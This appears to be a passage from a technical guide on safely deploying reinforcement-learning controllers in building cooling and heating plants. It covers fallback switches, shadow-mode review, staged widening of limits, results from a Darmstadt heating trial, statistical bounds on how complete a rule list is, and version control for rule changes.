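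Comparisons of this kind mostly find rules that are too tight. An energy-saving agent repeatedly runs into the rules that increase energy use, so the team questions those. A limit that is too loose never restricts the agent, so nobody reviews it. After a few months of such reviews, the list could be looser overall without being more accurate. One safeguard is to review an equal number of limits that the agent has never reached.

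### Fallbacks in the cooling trial

In the trial, the existing controller ran each plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but the plant accepted them only after an operator of the building management system turned on a switch.

Control returned automatically to the existing controller if the agent broke a constraint by more than the permitted tolerance or produced no action because of a bug or a conflict. The developers and Trane could also disable the agent by hand, and Trane then had to turn the switch back on before the agent could resume. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds a similar pattern in other production systems, which restrict reinforcement learning to a narrow part of the decision and keep the surrounding controller.

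A good fallback can hide a fault in the rules. If the humid limit and the rate limit conflict every muggy afternoon, the existing controller takes over each time and the building stays comfortable. The monthly report may show only that the agent ran for fewer hours. The system should therefore record the cause, the readings and the last action at each handover. Luo and colleagues found some data faults only because the agent had lost control of the plant.

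The handover can also provide evidence about the rules. If the existing controller responds to humid air by cutting the setpoint from 47 to 44°F in one step, it breaks the agent's rate limit. If the chiller handles this well every time, the limit is probably too strict.

### Shadow mode

A missing rule produces neither an empty feasible set nor a recorded violation. Simulation is unlikely to reveal it, because a simulator checks only what its designers thought to include. Few agents are tested outside simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies had applied their agents in real buildings.

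In shadow mode, the agent receives live readings and proposes actions, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. People can object to a proposal before it does harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places this stage after offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator and replay in a digital twin. A limited live trial follows, and full deployment comes only after the team has tested its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old controller.

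Ali and colleagues' hotel agent has been proposing valve positions for 104 cooling units in shadow mode since 19 September 2026. It generally proposed more cooling for warmer rooms, which was the right direction. But on the fan-coil units, a type it had not trained on, its proposals kept jumping between extreme valve positions. The fans were also off in 23% of the records from these units, although they had always been on in the data used to prepare the agent. Energy readings were unavailable until a meter was repaired.

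Those jumps could point to a missing rule about valve wear. The hotel's software already limits valve movement to 10 percentage points per five minutes, so a valve would need at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. But it could still move back and forth at that speed all day. A technician would have to say how many reversals a day the valve can take.

Shadow mode can't show what would happen if the plant followed the agent's proposals. Suppose the existing controller holds the water at 44°F and the agent proposes 45°F every five minutes, so a reviewer sees the same small change all afternoon and accepts it. Under the agent's control, the water would reach 45°F after the first proposal, and the next might be 46°F, then 47°F. Nobody reviewed those later proposals because the plant never reached the conditions that would have produced them. Ali and colleagues likewise conclude that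 their shadow and replay tests can show whether the agent is fit to take control, but that only a live pilot can show whether it does better.

### Choosing which proposals to review

Reviewers can't check all 288 proposals a day, so they need a selection. It is worth including proposals close to a limit, because the agent may stay near that limit far longer than the existing controller ever did, and proposals far from past practice, because people may never have had to judge them before.

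Ali and colleagues measure distance from past practice by comparing the agent's valve position with the existing controller's. They calculate the median and 90th percentile of the difference and the share of proposals within 10 percentage points. For differences of at least 5 points, they also check how often the agent moved the valve in the physically sensible direction. An agent that copied the existing controller would score perfectly on distance but save nothing and reveal no missing rules. The measure is therefore better for finding proposals to discuss than for judging the agent.

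With several settings, the engineer also has to look at combinations. Past records might include chilled water at 40°F, but only with strong flow, and weak flow, but only with water at 48°F or warmer. An action that combines 40°F with weak flow looks ordinary if the software checks one setting at a time, yet it could freeze water inside the chiller. A better measure is the distance to the most similar past record:

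$$d(s,a)=\min_i\sum_j\frac{|z_j-z_{ij}|}{w_j}$$

z contains all the readings and settings for the proposal, z<sub>i</sub> contains those of past record i, and w<sub>j</sub> is a typical variation in quantity j. Scaling by w<sub>j</sub> lets the formula add temperatures and flows.

A daily session could cover the ten proposals closest to a limit, the ten furthest from past practice and ten chosen at random. At a minute each, the session would take half an hour. The random ones matter because the other twenty reflect the engineer's idea of what might look wrong. The engineer should also mix in some of the existing controller's commands without labels. If the operator rejects those as often as the proposals, the operator may be objecting to how the commands are presented, or to some behavior of the existing controller that nobody had questioned.

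### Widening the limits in stages

When the agent takes control, the engineer can start with limits much narrower than the final ones. If the existing controller always used 44°F, the engineer might allow the agent 43 to 45°F for two weeks, then 42 to 46°F, and keep widening the range until it reaches the limits in the register. Changing one setting's range at a time makes it easier to trace a complaint to its cause. The drawback is a slow start, because the agent can't save much energy within narrow limits or learn much about actions it isn't allowed to take.

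A stage has to last long enough to include the conditions that matter. The hotel system's software can move an agent from shadow to active status after five hours if it predicts violations less than 40% of the time, and moves it back if the measured rate reaches 60%. A separate setting still blocks commands to the valves until someone marks the unit as live. Five hours may be enough to test the connections, but it is far too short to find missing rules because it doesn't include both a night and an afternoon.

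Complaints can also reveal missing rules, but only after people have been uncomfortable. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of an agent in an occupied house. The agent saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 3 to 38%). The occupants reported discomfort three times, once soon after the agent started and twice around the middle of the month. The safety layer's minimum setpoint of 17°C was evidently too low to keep them comfortable. A controller that planned with a conventional model saved about 18% and kept the occupants acceptably comfortable.

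### A heating plant in 2026

The trial in Darmstadt that Lademann and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rule is missing. The agent controlled a boiler, a storage tank and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. Every three minutes, it set the boiler and each unit to off or to one of two temperature setpoints, and set the tank to charge, discharge or do nothing. Three options for each of the four devices give 81 combinations, before the mask removes those that would stop a unit within three hours of starting.

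The designers took these options from the existing controller's strategy to make the agent more stable, but this also limited how much the agent could improve. The agent received the tank temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and the running time of each unit, but no forecasts.

The controller learned in a simulator, using seven-day training periods that covered daily and weekly price patterns. In *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, Lademann, Clement and colleagues compared an earlier version of the simulator with the real plant for 24 hours. That version underestimated electricity use by 13.3% and gas use by 11.6%. The version used in the trial had errors of 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. Several of its fitted values were at the limits of their permitted ranges, a sign that the model or the measurements still contained errors.

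According to *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the scenarios came from records between August 2024 and December 2025. The experiments at the real factory repeated the same heat demand, electricity demand and production mode for each controller, but the team couldn't match the starting temperatures.

| Measure | Existing controller, 90 simulated days | Agent, 90 simulated days | Existing controller, 3 real days | Agent, 3 real days |
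|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The agent's operating cost was 18% lower than the existing controller's in simulation but about 4% higher at the factory. Three days with different starting temperatures are too few to draw firm conclusions about the cost difference. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was three times the existing controller's. The agent ran stably, and its emissions were slightly lower.

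Both in simulation and at the factory, the agent kept the storage tank always active and often switched it between charging and discharging. It never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues think that using the tank this way made the plant more stable by providing a larger buffer, but the agent did not exploit changing electricity prices. They mainly blame the lack of forecasts, the reward weights together with delayed rewards, and a discount factor that gave later rewards too little weight.

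The designers set the reward's weights by reference to the existing controller. This can produce reasonable weights for terms already in the reward, but it can't add missing ones. The reward penalized switching equipment on, but because the tank was always active, a change from charging to discharging may not have counted as switching on. If so, the agent could reverse the flow repeatedly without a penalty.

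### A broken rule or only an expectation

Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may be less willing to accept an agent that behaves so differently from the existing controller, but they don't report any operator objections or damage. To decide whether the agent broke an unstated rule, someone would have to ask what goes wrong if the plant keeps running this way.

The storage tank may well need a rule limiting reversals, because frequent ones may wear out valves and pumps. Constant switching might also mix the hot and cool water, which a system in the tank keeps in separate layers. If a technician confirms either problem, the rule record needs a limit such as a minimum time between reversals or a maximum number per day. If the equipment can tolerate the switching, the behavior is merely unfamiliar and needs no rule.

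The idle unit is different. Leaving it off for three days probably does no harm, and a plant may keep a spare unit off for much longer. After 90 days, as in the simulation, the owner might worry that the unit won't start when the other one fails, or that one unit will wear out years before the other. Leaving a unit idle could therefore be harmless in the real trial but break a rule over a whole season, so the question to the operator has to include a duration.

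The agent's average running time in simulation was 4.4 hours, which satisfied the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, but it started the units about 3.5 times as often per running hour as the existing controller did. Lademann and colleagues note that longer runs are generally better for the units. This preference has no agreed limit, so the operator and the designers should decide how much extra wear to accept for a lower energy bill.

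If nobody can name any harm, the behaviour still belongs in the register as an expectation, with an explanation for the operators. Otherwise an operator may switch the agent off for doing something harmless. Turning every expectation into a constraint would make the rules excessive again, leaving the agent able to do little except imitate the old controller.

### When the list is complete enough

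Nobody can prove that a list of rules is complete, but a team can limit how often it should expect to find a new one. Suppose reviewers examine the agent's behaviour every day and find no new rule for n days. If the chance of finding one is p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

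$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 90 quiet days, the bound is about 3.3% per day, so new rules could still be appearing about once every 30 days. The team needs 299 quiet days to lower the bound to 1% per day, and about three quiet years to lower it to one new rule a year.

The bound covers only rules whose violations the reviewers would notice. If they catch only half of the days on which the agent breaks an unstated rule, the bound on the share of such days is about 6.5%. It also counts a minor annoyance and a frozen chiller equally, so a team can't rely on it for rare and serious events.

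Ninety calendar days may provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. If the weather stays similar for five days at a time, the plant may have had only 18 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 15%. In the cooling trial, the agent controlled each plant on alternate days, so 90 calendar days would have included only 45 days under the agent's control, giving a bound of 6.4%.

The bound no longer holds in a new season because the agent meets conditions that didn't occur on the earlier days. In winter, a plant may switch to free cooling, which has its own actions and limits. An agent could run from July to September without a problem and then break an unstated rule on the first cold night.

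Retraining also invalidates it, because the retrained agent may choose different actions in the same weather. This is a problem for an agent like the one in the trial, which retrained every day. A team could instead test the learning procedure, but it would then have to assume that the agent will change as much between today and tomorrow as it did between yesterday and today. That assumption is more plausible once the agent's behaviour has settled than in the first few weeks.

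Two reviewers working separately can provide another check. If one finds 12 missing rules, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, they have found 14 in total. If the two find rules independently, the estimated number of discoverable rules is

$$\frac{12\times 10}{8}=15$$

so about one is still missing. The real number is probably higher, because a rule that is hard for one reviewer to notice is usually hard for the other as well.

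Such figures are better for deciding whether the agent is ready for the next stage than for declaring the list of rules finished. Before the team starts counting, it should write down how many quiet days it requires, which operating modes they must include and what counts as a new rule. Otherwise, late in the count, the team will be tempted to dismiss a complaint as a matter of taste rather than count it as a new rule.

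### Changing the rules safely

A plant's rules, equipment and software keep changing after the agent takes control. During the cooling trial, the program that passed the agent's actions to the equipment changed several times. Such a change can alter the effect of a rule, as can recalibrating a thermometer.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone edits a limit or a guard | Conflict search, example traces for the rule's owner, and shadow mode if the agent gains new actions |
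| A technician replaces or recalibrates a sensor | Comparison of readings before and after, and a check of every rule that uses the sensor |
| The developers retrain the agent | Replay on recorded situations, review of the largest differences, and a new count of quiet days |
| The plant gets new equipment or tenants | Interviews and hazard analysis for the affected rules |
| A new season or operating mode begins | Narrower limits and more frequent review at first |

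Each edit to a rule needs a version number, the old and new wording, a reason and the owner's approval. The plant's log should record which version applied to each decision. Without that record, an engineer investigating a complaint from June can't tell whether the agent broke the rule or followed an earlier version of it.

Ali and colleagues already manage their software in a similar way. They never reuse a version label, and the running system reports which policy is active. In the second version of their agent, the software tests a newly trained policy each night on recorded Sundays held out of training. If the policy passes, the software installs it in a single step. The team can restore the previous policy by copying one file, and a rule list needs to be just as quick to restore. For a plant that serves offices, however, Sundays alone would be a poor test.

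A tightened limit still needs testing because it can empty the feasible set. For example, lowering the humid limit from 46 to 44°F creates the conflict with the rate limit at any plant where the agent starts from 47°F. In an emergency, the operator should switch the agent off first and edit the rules afterwards.

Temporary changes also need an end date. If a manager raises a limit to 48°F while a chiller is under repair, and nobody changes it back, the agent will keep using the extra three degrees after the repair. The software can restore the old limit automatically on the recorded date, as long as someone has checked that restoring it won't leave the agent without a permitted action.
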